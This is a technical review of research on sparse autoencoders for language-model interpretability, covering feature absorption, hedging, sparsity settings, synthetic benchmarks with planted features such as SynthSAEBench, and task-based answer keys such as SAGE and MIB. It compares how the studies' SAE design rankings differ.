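Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B. They needed a general property with many specific cases, and they chose the first letter of a word because it is easy to label and the model can spell. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded its activations on the word, here "dog". They trained a linear probe on these activations for each letter. They then searched the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents per SAE. In each SAE, they found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

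No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0.

One latent in an SAE on the third layer detected words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although both the probe and the model could identify its first letter. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

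Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the model's score for S, relative to the average of the other letters, far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed only the part of the latent orthogonal to the probe's direction, the effect was no longer significant. The model was therefore getting the letter from the part of the latent that pointed along the probe.

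They turned the case into an automatic test. It counts an absorption when three things hold on a word that the probe classifies correctly:

- All the main latents for the letter are silent.
- Removing one other latent hurts the spelling much more than removing any of the rest.
- That latent's direction has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe.

The test allows for several main latents because some SAEs have one for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". This split does little harm because both latents are easy to identify.

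Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The toy calculation would suggest this, because a wider dictionary has more room for specific latents and stronger pressure towards sparsity increases the benefit of turning off the general one. The rates are less certain. Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by looking at examples, and they consider the test conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to a later token.

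### Too few latents in the dictionary

A narrower dictionary may reduce absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that it brings a different problem, which they call hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing a feature that has no latent into the latent of a correlated feature.

The smallest case has one latent and two features, a parent and a child that never fires without it. The parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The SAE has no offsets and uses the same direction to encode and decode. If the latent points exactly along the parent, the SAE misses the child on 10% of inputs, for an expected squared error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the latent leans about 17 degrees towards the child, which gives it a cosine of 0.96 with the parent and 0.29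 with the child. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because mixing in the child doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

Chanin and colleagues also trained one-latent SAEs on two features in 50 dimensions, and the outcome depended on how the features co-occurred.

- Independent features gave a correct latent. The SAE's offset contained the other feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to how often it fired.
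- A child that fired on 20% of its parent's inputs, and never elsewhere, entered the latent at about a quarter of the parent's weight, in both encoder and decoder.
- With two positively correlated features that could each fire alone, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
- With negatively correlated features, the latent contained a *negative* amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

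SAEs with two latents recovered the correlated features, whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the problem was width. Language-model SAEs are almost certainly too narrow, since even very wide ones appear to miss features.

One way to measure hedging without ground truth is to add 64 latents to a copy of a trained SAE, train the copy and the original further for equally long, and compare the decoder directions of the old latents in the two versions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. The *hedging degree* is the average change along the new latents' directions, minus the change along 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, it was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

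In one example, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets, so the example fits the explanation. The measure is less conclusive than the toy models because an old latent could also change when the new one takes over some of its inputs, as in ordinary splitting. Without ground truth, it is hard to tell which cause is responsible.

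Nested training reduces absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, but their smallest group of latents hedges because it is in effect a very narrow SAE. Absorption subtracts the child feature from the parent latent's encoder while hedging adds it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel by changing the small group's weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five nested groups and gave each about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. They don't expect a single set of weights to balance every parent and child.

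### Too few latents on each input

Even with enough latents for every feature, an SAE can learn the wrong features if it may use only a few latents at a time. Suppose two features at right angles fire together on 30% of inputs and each fires alone on 10%, and the SAE may use one latent per input, with no offsets. The true dictionary reconstructs each feature perfectly when it fires alone. When both fire, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1, so its expected error is 0.3.

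A dictionary containing the normalised sum $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $d_1$ perfectly reconstructs both the pair and the first feature alone. When only the second feature fires, the best reconstruction uses the sum with a value of 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. This happens on 10% of inputs, so the expected error is 0.05. The true dictionary has an explained variance of 0.38, while this wrong one has 0.90.

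Inputs in this example contain only 0.8 features on average, which is below the limit of one latent, but the limit still causes trouble because three inputs in ten contain two features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) prove more generally that if some inputs contain more features than the number of latents the SAE may use, a small change to the true dictionary lowers the reconstruction error.

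They demonstrated the effect with five features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They initialized another SAE at the correct dictionary, but training it with an L0 of 1.8 moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when there was no correlation.

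The proof does not quite predict these results. It assumes an SAE without offsets, in which any two features that sometimes fire together should mix positively, even if they are uncorrelated or fire together less often than chance. The SAEs in the experiment had offsets, which probably explains the difference. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, as in the hedging experiment with independent features, so the latents pick up only what depends on the correlation.

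A larger toy model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 features active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features. With an L0 of 18 it still learned many of them, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Papers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot a method that found the true features would have a higher error than one that mixed them.

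SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still ended with many wrong directions, whereas SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features. The right L0 also depends on dictionary size. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the directions were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features, but even then the latents still showed hedging.

### Finding a suitable L0 without a key

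Since the true L0 of a language model is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between all pairs of directions in the dictionary:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{L(L-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|$$

The idea behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ is that if many latents contain a piece of the same common feature, they will resemble one another. In the toy model with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

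They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once the L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200 on a set of more than 100 labelled tasks. Most of the public SAEs whose L0 they could look up had an L0 below 100.

Two measures with different weaknesses agree, which is decent evidence that many SAEs use too few latents but weaker evidence that 200 is the correct number. In the fifth layer of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, and its minimum lay somewhere in that range. At an L0 of 750 in another layer, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so perhaps no single value suits every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the proxy mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low.

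$c_{\text{dec}}$ also cannot detect some wrong dictionaries. The four diagonals, for example, get the same score as the planted directions because in both dictionaries the directions are at right angles or opposite to one another. Anders and colleagues tried adding a similar quantity to the training loss, but it did not help their SAEs find the planted colours and shapes.

### Whether a composed direction can be a real feature

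One commenter argued that the SAEs of Anders and colleagues had not failed, because the activations contained no trace of the directions the experimenters had in mind and the SAEs had found four directions that described the activations equally well. This is right for the first experiment, since four features that fire one at a time, one for each combination of colour and shape, would produce exactly the same activations. No method that sees only the activations could tell which account is true, so the answer key records only the experimenters' choice.

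The same applies to the absorption arithmetic. If one feature along $d_1$ fired on 20% of inputs and another along $d_1 + d_2$ fired on a different 10%, the activations would be identical to those in the absorption example, and the absorbed dictionary would describe them perfectly.

Anders accepted that his data could be generated from a different set of directions, but he thought the difference would matter in a language model. An SAE might learn one latent for "the" in one context and others for "the" in other contexts, and he did not know how to recover "the" in general from those. He was also unsure whether "the" is a feature. One argument for preferring separate features is that they need fewer latents. Five colours and three shapes take eight latents if learned separately, but fifteen if each combination has its own. A dictionary of combinations also has no latent for a pair that was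 missing from the training data.

More varied data can show whether an SAE is wrong to miss the planted features. In the third experiment, most activations lay exactly along the planted directions, so the data favoured those directions and an SAE that missed them was wrong. The variants of the absorption experiment with varying strengths, or with a child that sometimes appears alone, also contain evidence for two separate features, but the SAEs still partly absorbed one into the other.

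For a trained network, one can also look at how it uses its activations. The first-letter study is the best evidence here that absorption loses something real. The direction that the probe had learned from words starting with S in general helped the model identify the S in "short". An answer key that treated "short" as a single indivisible feature would leave out that direction. But the test shows this only for prompts about spelling, where the experimenters had chosen the property in advance.

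The objection has much less force against hedging and a low L0. In those cases the mixture changes with the number of latents or the L0 even though the model and its activations stay the same, so it can hardly be a fact about the model. Negative mixtures are especially hard to defend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative Harry Potter component only because the two rarely occur together, and it is hard to think of a ground truth that would make such a latent correct.

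## Two large synthetic tests from 2026 and why their rankings differ

Toy models with a few features can show how a single kind of error arises, but not which SAE design works best when thousands of features overlap, differ in frequency and depend on one another. Two papers from 2026 report tests on that scale, and they rank the designs differently. Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the planted features on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment, Matryoshka SAEs missed nearly all the planted features, while plain TopK SAEs, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test, found almost all of them in the simpler of two settings.

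### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew the directions at random and then pushed them slightly further apart with 100 steps of gradient descent. They measure crowding by taking each feature's absolute cosine with its nearest neighbour and averaging over all features:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

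The value is about 0.15. For $N$ random directions in $n$ dimensions it is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N / n}$, or 0.16 here. The paper prints this formula without the 2, which would give 0.11, too low to match the reported value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

The generator then decides which features fire. Each feature has a target frequency $p_i$, which falls in proportion to one over the square root of its rank and is scaled to lie between 40% and 0.05%. This imitates the way a few words or concepts are very common and most are rare. For every input, the generator draws one number $g_i$ per feature from a correlated normal distribution, and the feature fires if

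$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a cut-off on the normal curve. A feature with a frequency of 5%, for example, fires when its number exceeds 1.64. Because the generator draws new numbers for each input, features with correlated numbers really do fire together more often, unlike those in the 2022 experiment by Sharkey and colleagues.

A full table of correlations between 16,384 features would have 268 million entries, so the generator uses 25 shared factors instead. Each feature's number is a weighted sum of the factors plus its own noise. With the benchmark's settings, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05 in either direction. A correlation of +0.05 is enough to make two features that each fire on 5% of inputs co-occur about a fifth more often than they would by chance.

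The trees create much stronger dependence. There are 128 of them, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which makes 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features are not in any tree. A child can fire only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Only one sibling can fire at a time, so if several would fire, the generator keeps one at random and turns off the rest.

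These rules would make the specific features much rarer than intended, so the generator raises their firing probabilities beforehand. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 1%. Each child must then fire on 10% of the inputs where the parent fires. Because its three siblings compete with it, the generator multiplies that 10% by 1 + 3 × 0.1, which gives the child a 13% chance. The correction is approximate because it treats siblings as independent.

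Finally, each active feature gets a strength drawn from a normal distribution, with negative values set to zero. The mean strength runs from 5 for the first features in the list to 4 for the last. A child's strength scales with its parent's, so if "dog" is 20% stronger than its average, "golden retriever" becomes 20% stronger too. The activation is the sum of the active directions, weighted by strength, plus a small constant vector. On average, 34 features are active and the activation has a length of 28, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched to a layer of Pythia-160m, a small open language model.

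### Why the SAEs have only 4,096 latents

The recommended SAE has one latent for every four planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they believe SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. An SAE of this width can still get a perfect MCC by learning 4,096 features cleanly.

But the reconstruction loss discourages this, because a narrow SAE can lower its error by hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and think a better design should solve the problem. They conclude that SAE design and training are the bottleneck, since the planted features are linear directions by construction. That follows for narrow SAEs, but the benchmark's standard setting can't show how much of the shortfall would remain if every feature could have its own latent.

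### Scores on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs: L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. They used 200 million activations per SAE, varied the L0 from 15 to 45, and repeated each setting with five random seeds. Most scores varied little between seeds.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost identically at an L0 of 20 or 25. Matryoshka did worse at the lowest L0, apparently because many of its latents almost never fired. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by giving each nested group its own auxiliary loss, which trains inactive latents on the error left by that group.

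They also trained linear probes, with labels, on the 4,096 most common features, and these had a mean F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. A linear readout of the activations can therefore detect common features almost perfectly, and the SAEs fail to use all of the information available. The size of the gap between the probes and the SAEs is less certain, because the probes had a threshold tuned to maximise F1 for each feature, whereas a latent counts as firing at any value above zero. The two averages also cover different sets of features, because each latent is graded on whichever feature it matches best.

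A higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision, as it had for first-letter latents in Gemma Scope. Most designs did well at an L0 of about 25, which is below the average of 34 features present per input. This makes sense because the dictionary had room for only a quarter of the features.

The ranking mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the generator. Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 but improved reconstruction for every design except Matryoshka, whose results they attribute to dead latents. Changing the number of correlation factors from 1 to 100 had almost no effect. The ranking changed most clearly when they let features vary much more in strength. L1 SAEs then had the best MCC, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain. MCC rose and F1 fell for every design, because strong firings reveal a feature's direction, while weak ones are hard to distinguish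 from the overlap of other features.

### Matching Pursuit and the overlap between directions

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It chooses its latents one at a time, starting with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = x$. At each step it finds the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$l_t = \arg\max_i\; w_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}$$

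It repeats this $k$ times. If it chooses the same latent more than once, it adds the values together. The training loss is the squared length of what remains after the last repetition.

This is appealing when directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the first feature is present, at strength 1. An encoder that reads the activation along both directions gets 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so it needs an offset to keep the second latent at zero. Matching Pursuit chooses the first latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing for the second latent to pick up, so the second latent is zero without an offset.

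On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. By the approximation above, the nearest-neighbour cosine falls from about 0.28 to 0.11 over this range. They kept the L0 at 25 and used less training data for the smaller spaces. As the directions became more crowded, explained variance fell for every design except Matching Pursuit, where it rose even though its MCC and F1 fell.

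Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions. This is plausible because each choice reduces the squared error by $(w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)^2$, whether or not the latent's feature is present. Once the algorithm has subtracted the features that have good latents, it chooses any latents whose directions happen to resemble the residual, which includes parts of the many features without a latent. A fixed number of directions also covers a lower-dimensional space more densely, so these accidental matches improve as the number of dimensions falls.

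They suggest this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat, but one algorithm is limited evidence for such a general claim. Their version also always makes $k$ choices. Stopping when the remainder is small might prevent some of the accidental matches, but they left this out because earlier work had not shown that it helps.

### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler generator. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and let every feature fire independently, with no trees. Feature strengths came from a log-normal distribution centred on 1. They chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension. Earlier synthetic tests had used about two features per dimension.

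In one setting, every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so half the features fired on fewer than one input in 2,000. Both settings had 20 active features on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their dictionary size and sparsity matched the data. The threshold for recovery was a cosine of 0.8.

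| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still had an explained variance of about 0.67. With long-tailed frequencies, all four reached about 0.71.

The SAEs recovered mainly the most common features, and the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did, but missed some of the most common ones.

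With equal frequencies, three features out of 3,200 contribute almost nothing, so the SAE must have reconstructed the activations from wrong directions. This is not difficult in such a small space. With a greedy search over 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each choice would typically remove more than a tenth of the remaining squared error, and 20 choices would remove most of the error. An SAE's encoder can't search that well, but the SAE can adjust its directions during training.

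### The unexplained success of TopK

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeds because its strict limit of 20 latents per input leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. The explanation is a little surprising because the number of active features varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can use more latents on inputs with more active features, so it ought to suit the data better.

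TopK's result shows that the activations contain enough information to find the directions, so the other designs must have failed because of their loss or their training. One could separate these causes by starting a BatchTopK SAE at the planted dictionary and checking whether it moves away, as *Sparse but Wrong* did with five features.

Korznikov and colleagues changed their account of TopK between versions of the paper, but not the recovery figures. In an earlier version, they tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU in the main experiment, left TopK and Matryoshka to an appendix, and concluded that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. The revised abstract limits the failure to three of four designs. In the earlier appendix, they had dismissed TopK's success as an artifact of the simplified setting, partly because trained TopK SAEs did little better than partly random ones on a language model.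 That comparison doesn't explain why TopK succeeded on the synthetic data.

### How the two tests differ

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the ranking. The overlap in the second test and the measure of crowding in the fourth row are calculated from the published settings.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
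| Nearest-neighbour cosine | About 0.15 | Roughly 0.4 |
| $k \ln(N/k)$, for $k$ active features | 210 | 102 |
| Latents per planted feature | 0.25 | 1 |
| Frequencies | Long-tailed | Equal or long-tailed |
| Dependence between features | Trees, exclusive siblings, weak correlations | None |
| Main scores | MCC, and F1 averaged over latents | Share of planted features above a cosine of 0.8 |
| Plain TopK | Not tested | Tested |

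The simpler generator is harder in at least one way, because its directions overlap far more. Korznikov and colleagues matched the ratio of features to dimensions found in language-model SAEs, but overlap also depends on the number of dimensions. With 32 features per dimension in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, random directions would have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.1. Reaching 0.4 in that space would take on the order of $10^{80}$ random directions. Real features need not be random, and related ones may lie much closer together, but that would be a different kind of overlap from the one in this test.

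The crowding makes it hard to tell which features are active, even with a perfect dictionary. If a latent reads the activation along the exact direction of an absent feature, small overlaps with the active features still produce a reading. Its typical size is the activation's length divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This is about 1 on SynthSAEBench, where feature strengths are 4 to 5, but roughly half the strength of a typical feature in the second test. On an average input in the second test, dozens of the 3,180 absent features would therefore read as strongly as a present one, which would hardly ever happen on SynthSAEBench. A trained encoder can use better reading directions, but the second test is still a much harder starting point.

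Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs that fail on independent features are unlikely to do better with realistic dependencies. Their test alone can't support this claim, because it removes one difficulty and adds another.

### Running the second paper's SAEs on the first paper's data

The one direct check on whether the data explain the conflicting rankings comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench with the hyperparameters from their own experiment and an L0 of either 20 or 100. They scored recovery by mean maximum cosine similarity.

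| Design | Mean maximum cosine, L0 of 20 | Mean maximum cosine, L0 of 100 | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

TopK was best again and Matryoshka was last. Matryoshka can come first or last on the same generator depending on who trains and grades it, so the difference between the two generators can't fully explain why the rankings differ. The result also weakens the idea that TopK succeeds only when features are independent.

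Dictionary width remains a strong candidate for explaining why the rankings differ. The paper doesn't state the width for this run, but if the average covers all 16,384 planted features, as in the main experiment, TopK must have had far more than 4,096 latents. A dictionary with 4,096 latents that learned 4,096 features perfectly and scored at chance on the rest would average only about 0.36. Blending four features into each latent would raise this to somewhat over 0.5. A score of 0.825 needs more than 10,000 latents. So the run probably changed the width along with the training and the score, and nobody has yet varied the width alone.

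The choice of score could also reverse a ranking without any change in the SAEs. F1 averaged over latents rewards a dictionary with clean latents, whichever features they detect, while an average over planted features rewards a dictionary that covers many of them, including the rare ones. The high scores at an L0 of 100 are based only on directions, so they do not reflect the loss of precision that probably results from activating three times as many latents as there are active features.

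The training recipes differ too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained Matryoshka with their improved auxiliary loss, which they found helped most at low L0. They also used nested groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three sizes equal the numbers of roots, children and grandchildren in their trees. This match may have favoured Matryoshka, but it is unlikely to account for its whole advantage, because Matryoshka also led in a variant with two children per parent and deeper trees, where the match is looser. All their reported variants contain trees, so their results don't show whether Matryoshka would still lead without them. Korznikov and colleagues used a much larger first group in their own experiment, containing half the latents.

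The most useful experiment still to be run would test plain TopK with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench and grade it by both MCC and F1. If TopK beat Matryoshka, the first ranking would be largely due to leaving TopK out. If it lost, width or training would be the more likely explanation for the second ranking.

### Reconstruction is a poor guide in both tests

Whichever ranking is right, both papers show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the planted features. The clearest evidence comes from the long-tailed setting, where all four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71 but TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit reconstructed best and recovered poorly, while Matryoshka did the reverse.

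Reconstruction is sometimes informative. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench at an L0 of 20, explained variance and recovery ranked the four designs in the same order. At an L0 of 100, only BatchTopK and JumpReLU swapped places, and they were nearly tied on both scores. A researcher who had no ground truth and chose by explained variance would have picked the right design in that run and the wrong one in the original SynthSAEBench comparison, and could not have used explained variance to tell the two cases apart.

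## Answer keys for more tasks and larger language models

In a real language model, an answer key can come from knowing how the model performs a task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They computed a supervised dictionary from labels and used it as the reference for grading SAEs. They could do this because earlier researchers had worked out by hand which parts of the model perform the task. Researchers have analyzed few other tasks this way, and larger models are harder to analyze. They have since tried to automate the analysis, to replace it with a simple hypothesis about how the model solves a task, or to train a model to have a trait they chose.

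### Automating the key for a task

*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the general approach of Makelov and colleagues so that it is easier to use on other tasks and models. It automates the search for the activations that carry a task's attributes, and it avoids training a new SAE for each place where it finds them.

An attribute is a fact about the prompt that the answer depends on, such as which name is the indirect object. To locate it, SAGE takes two prompts that differ only in that attribute. It then estimates how the model's answer would change if a single connection between two components carried the activation from the other prompt. Trying every connection in turn would be slow, so SAGE uses an approximation called attribution patching:

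$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e) \cdot \frac{g + g'}{2}$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the activations on the two prompts, and $L$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The gradients $g$ and $g'$ measure how sensitive $L$ is to the activation on each prompt. One forward and one backward pass per prompt give an estimate for every connection at once.

Venhoff and colleagues averaged these estimates over 250 pairs of prompts. They looked only at connections between attention heads, which move information between tokens, and kept the 300 strongest in the smaller models and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B. The estimates are rough, so the team checked them by replacing the activations on larger and larger groups of connections with their average values. They kept the group that changed the answer most and dropped attributes for which even that group had little effect.

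At each remaining location, they computed a supervised dictionary from 10,000 labelled prompts, with a direction for each value of each attribute. Makelov and colleagues had always added these directions at full strength, but SAGE adjusts their strengths to fit the activation.

### Reusing an SAE from the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues needed an SAE for every relevant vector inside every relevant attention head. SAGE instead uses public SAEs trained on the residual stream. Each head adds its output to this stream, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that a good SAE must therefore be able to reconstruct any important part of that output.

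SAGE runs the SAE on the residual stream and, from the latents that fire, keeps those whose directions have a dot product with the head's output that is at least average. It then finds the combination of these directions that best reproduces the output.

This saves a lot of training, but it also changes what the test measures. The SAE's encoder determines only which latents are available, and a least-squares fit sets their strengths. The fit can even make a strength negative, which the SAE could not do. An SAE whose latents fire at the wrong strengths may therefore score too high.

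The method can also grade an SAE unfairly. Suppose two heads always write their outputs together. The SAE can reconstruct the residual stream perfectly with one direction for their sum, but that direction may reproduce neither head's output well.

### What SAGE found

Venhoff and colleagues first applied SAGE to indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, using ten names. They then tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on a task that requires continuing a repeated pattern. The prompt contains a random sequence of tokens, a pattern of two names, the same random sequence again, and the beginning of the pattern. The attributes are the two names and their order.

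They used two tests from Makelov and colleagues. The first replaces activations with their reconstructions to see whether the model can still do the task, and also removes the reconstructions to see whether the model needs what they contain. The second edits the reconstruction to change one attribute and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. For an SAE, an edit swaps latents active on one prompt for latents active on another, up to 16 times.

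On indirect object identification, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both parts of the replacement test, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did worse. Even exchanging 16 latents had little effect when the aim was to change the subject or the order of the names.

On the pattern task, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. In Gemma-2-2B, 16 exchanges of SAE latents gave the right answer on 40% to 50% of examples for one group of locations. The wider of two SAEs did better there, especially with few exchanges. With two exchanges, it succeeded on about 25% of examples, compared with 5% for the narrower one.

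The labels in this key are certain because the experimenters wrote the prompts. It is less certain that the model stores each attribute as a separate direction, and good reconstruction alone can't show that it does. Ten names and two orders give 180 combinations. A dictionary could contain the average activation for each combination, with no direction for any single attribute, and reconstruct the training activations at least as well as a sum of attribute directions at fixed strengths. The successful edits are better evidence for separate directions, since the same direction for a name has to work with different partners and in both orders.

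Even a correct answer key covers very little of an SAE. Indirect object identification with ten names has 22 attribute values: ten possible indirect objects, ten possible subjects and two orders. Most of the 128,000 latents presumably never fire on these prompts, so the test does not evaluate them.

### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and the strongest claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour. In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) based a test on such changes.

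Each task has a causal model, a simple flow chart of the steps a language model might take. For two-digit addition, one step decides whether to carry a one. To test whether certain latents hold the carry variable, a researcher runs the language model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and records the latents' values. The researcher then runs it on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but sets the latents to the recorded values. If the latents hold only that variable, the language model should answer 32 instead of 42.

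Mueller and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The score is the percentage of input pairs on which the model gives the answer the flow chart predicts. A set of latents can fail by holding too much information as well as too little. If the latents in the example also held the tens digits, the model would answer 72.

SAEs have scores on four of the tasks:

- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.
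- School science questions with the same two variables.
- Two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry.
- Questions about cities, where the variables are the city's continent, country and language.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the test can separate the correct option's position from its letter, because the two questions may put the correct option in different positions and label their options with different letters. Swapping the position should then give the letter that labels the new position in the original question. Swapping the letter should give the correct letter from the other question.

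### Labels also choose the latents

Mueller and colleagues chose which latents to swap by training a mask on labelled pairs, rewarding choices that gave the right answers. They trained the same kind of mask on raw neurons. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that uses the labels to learn new directions for each variable.

The SAE score therefore measures an unsupervised dictionary together with a supervised choice of latents. The classification tests by Gao and colleagues used labels to select one latent per property. Here the mask can select any number of latents, and its training doesn't penalize selecting many, so a variable spread across hundreds of latents could score as well as one with its own latent.

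A low score is also hard to interpret, because the mask may fail to find the right latents even if they exist. The colour questions provide only about 100 training examples, and an SAE has many more latents to choose from than there are neurons.

The SAE's reconstruction error also counteracts the swap, because Mueller and colleagues add the error from the original input back after swapping the latents. Any part of the variable that the SAE failed to capture therefore keeps its old value. Neurons have no such error, so a mask over neurons can access all the information in the activation.

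### Scores for latents, neurons and DAS

The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-2B. The main number is an average over layers, and the number in brackets is the score at the best layer. The last column gives the scores for swapping the whole activation vector.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
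| Letter, colour questions | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Position, science questions | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter, science questions | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
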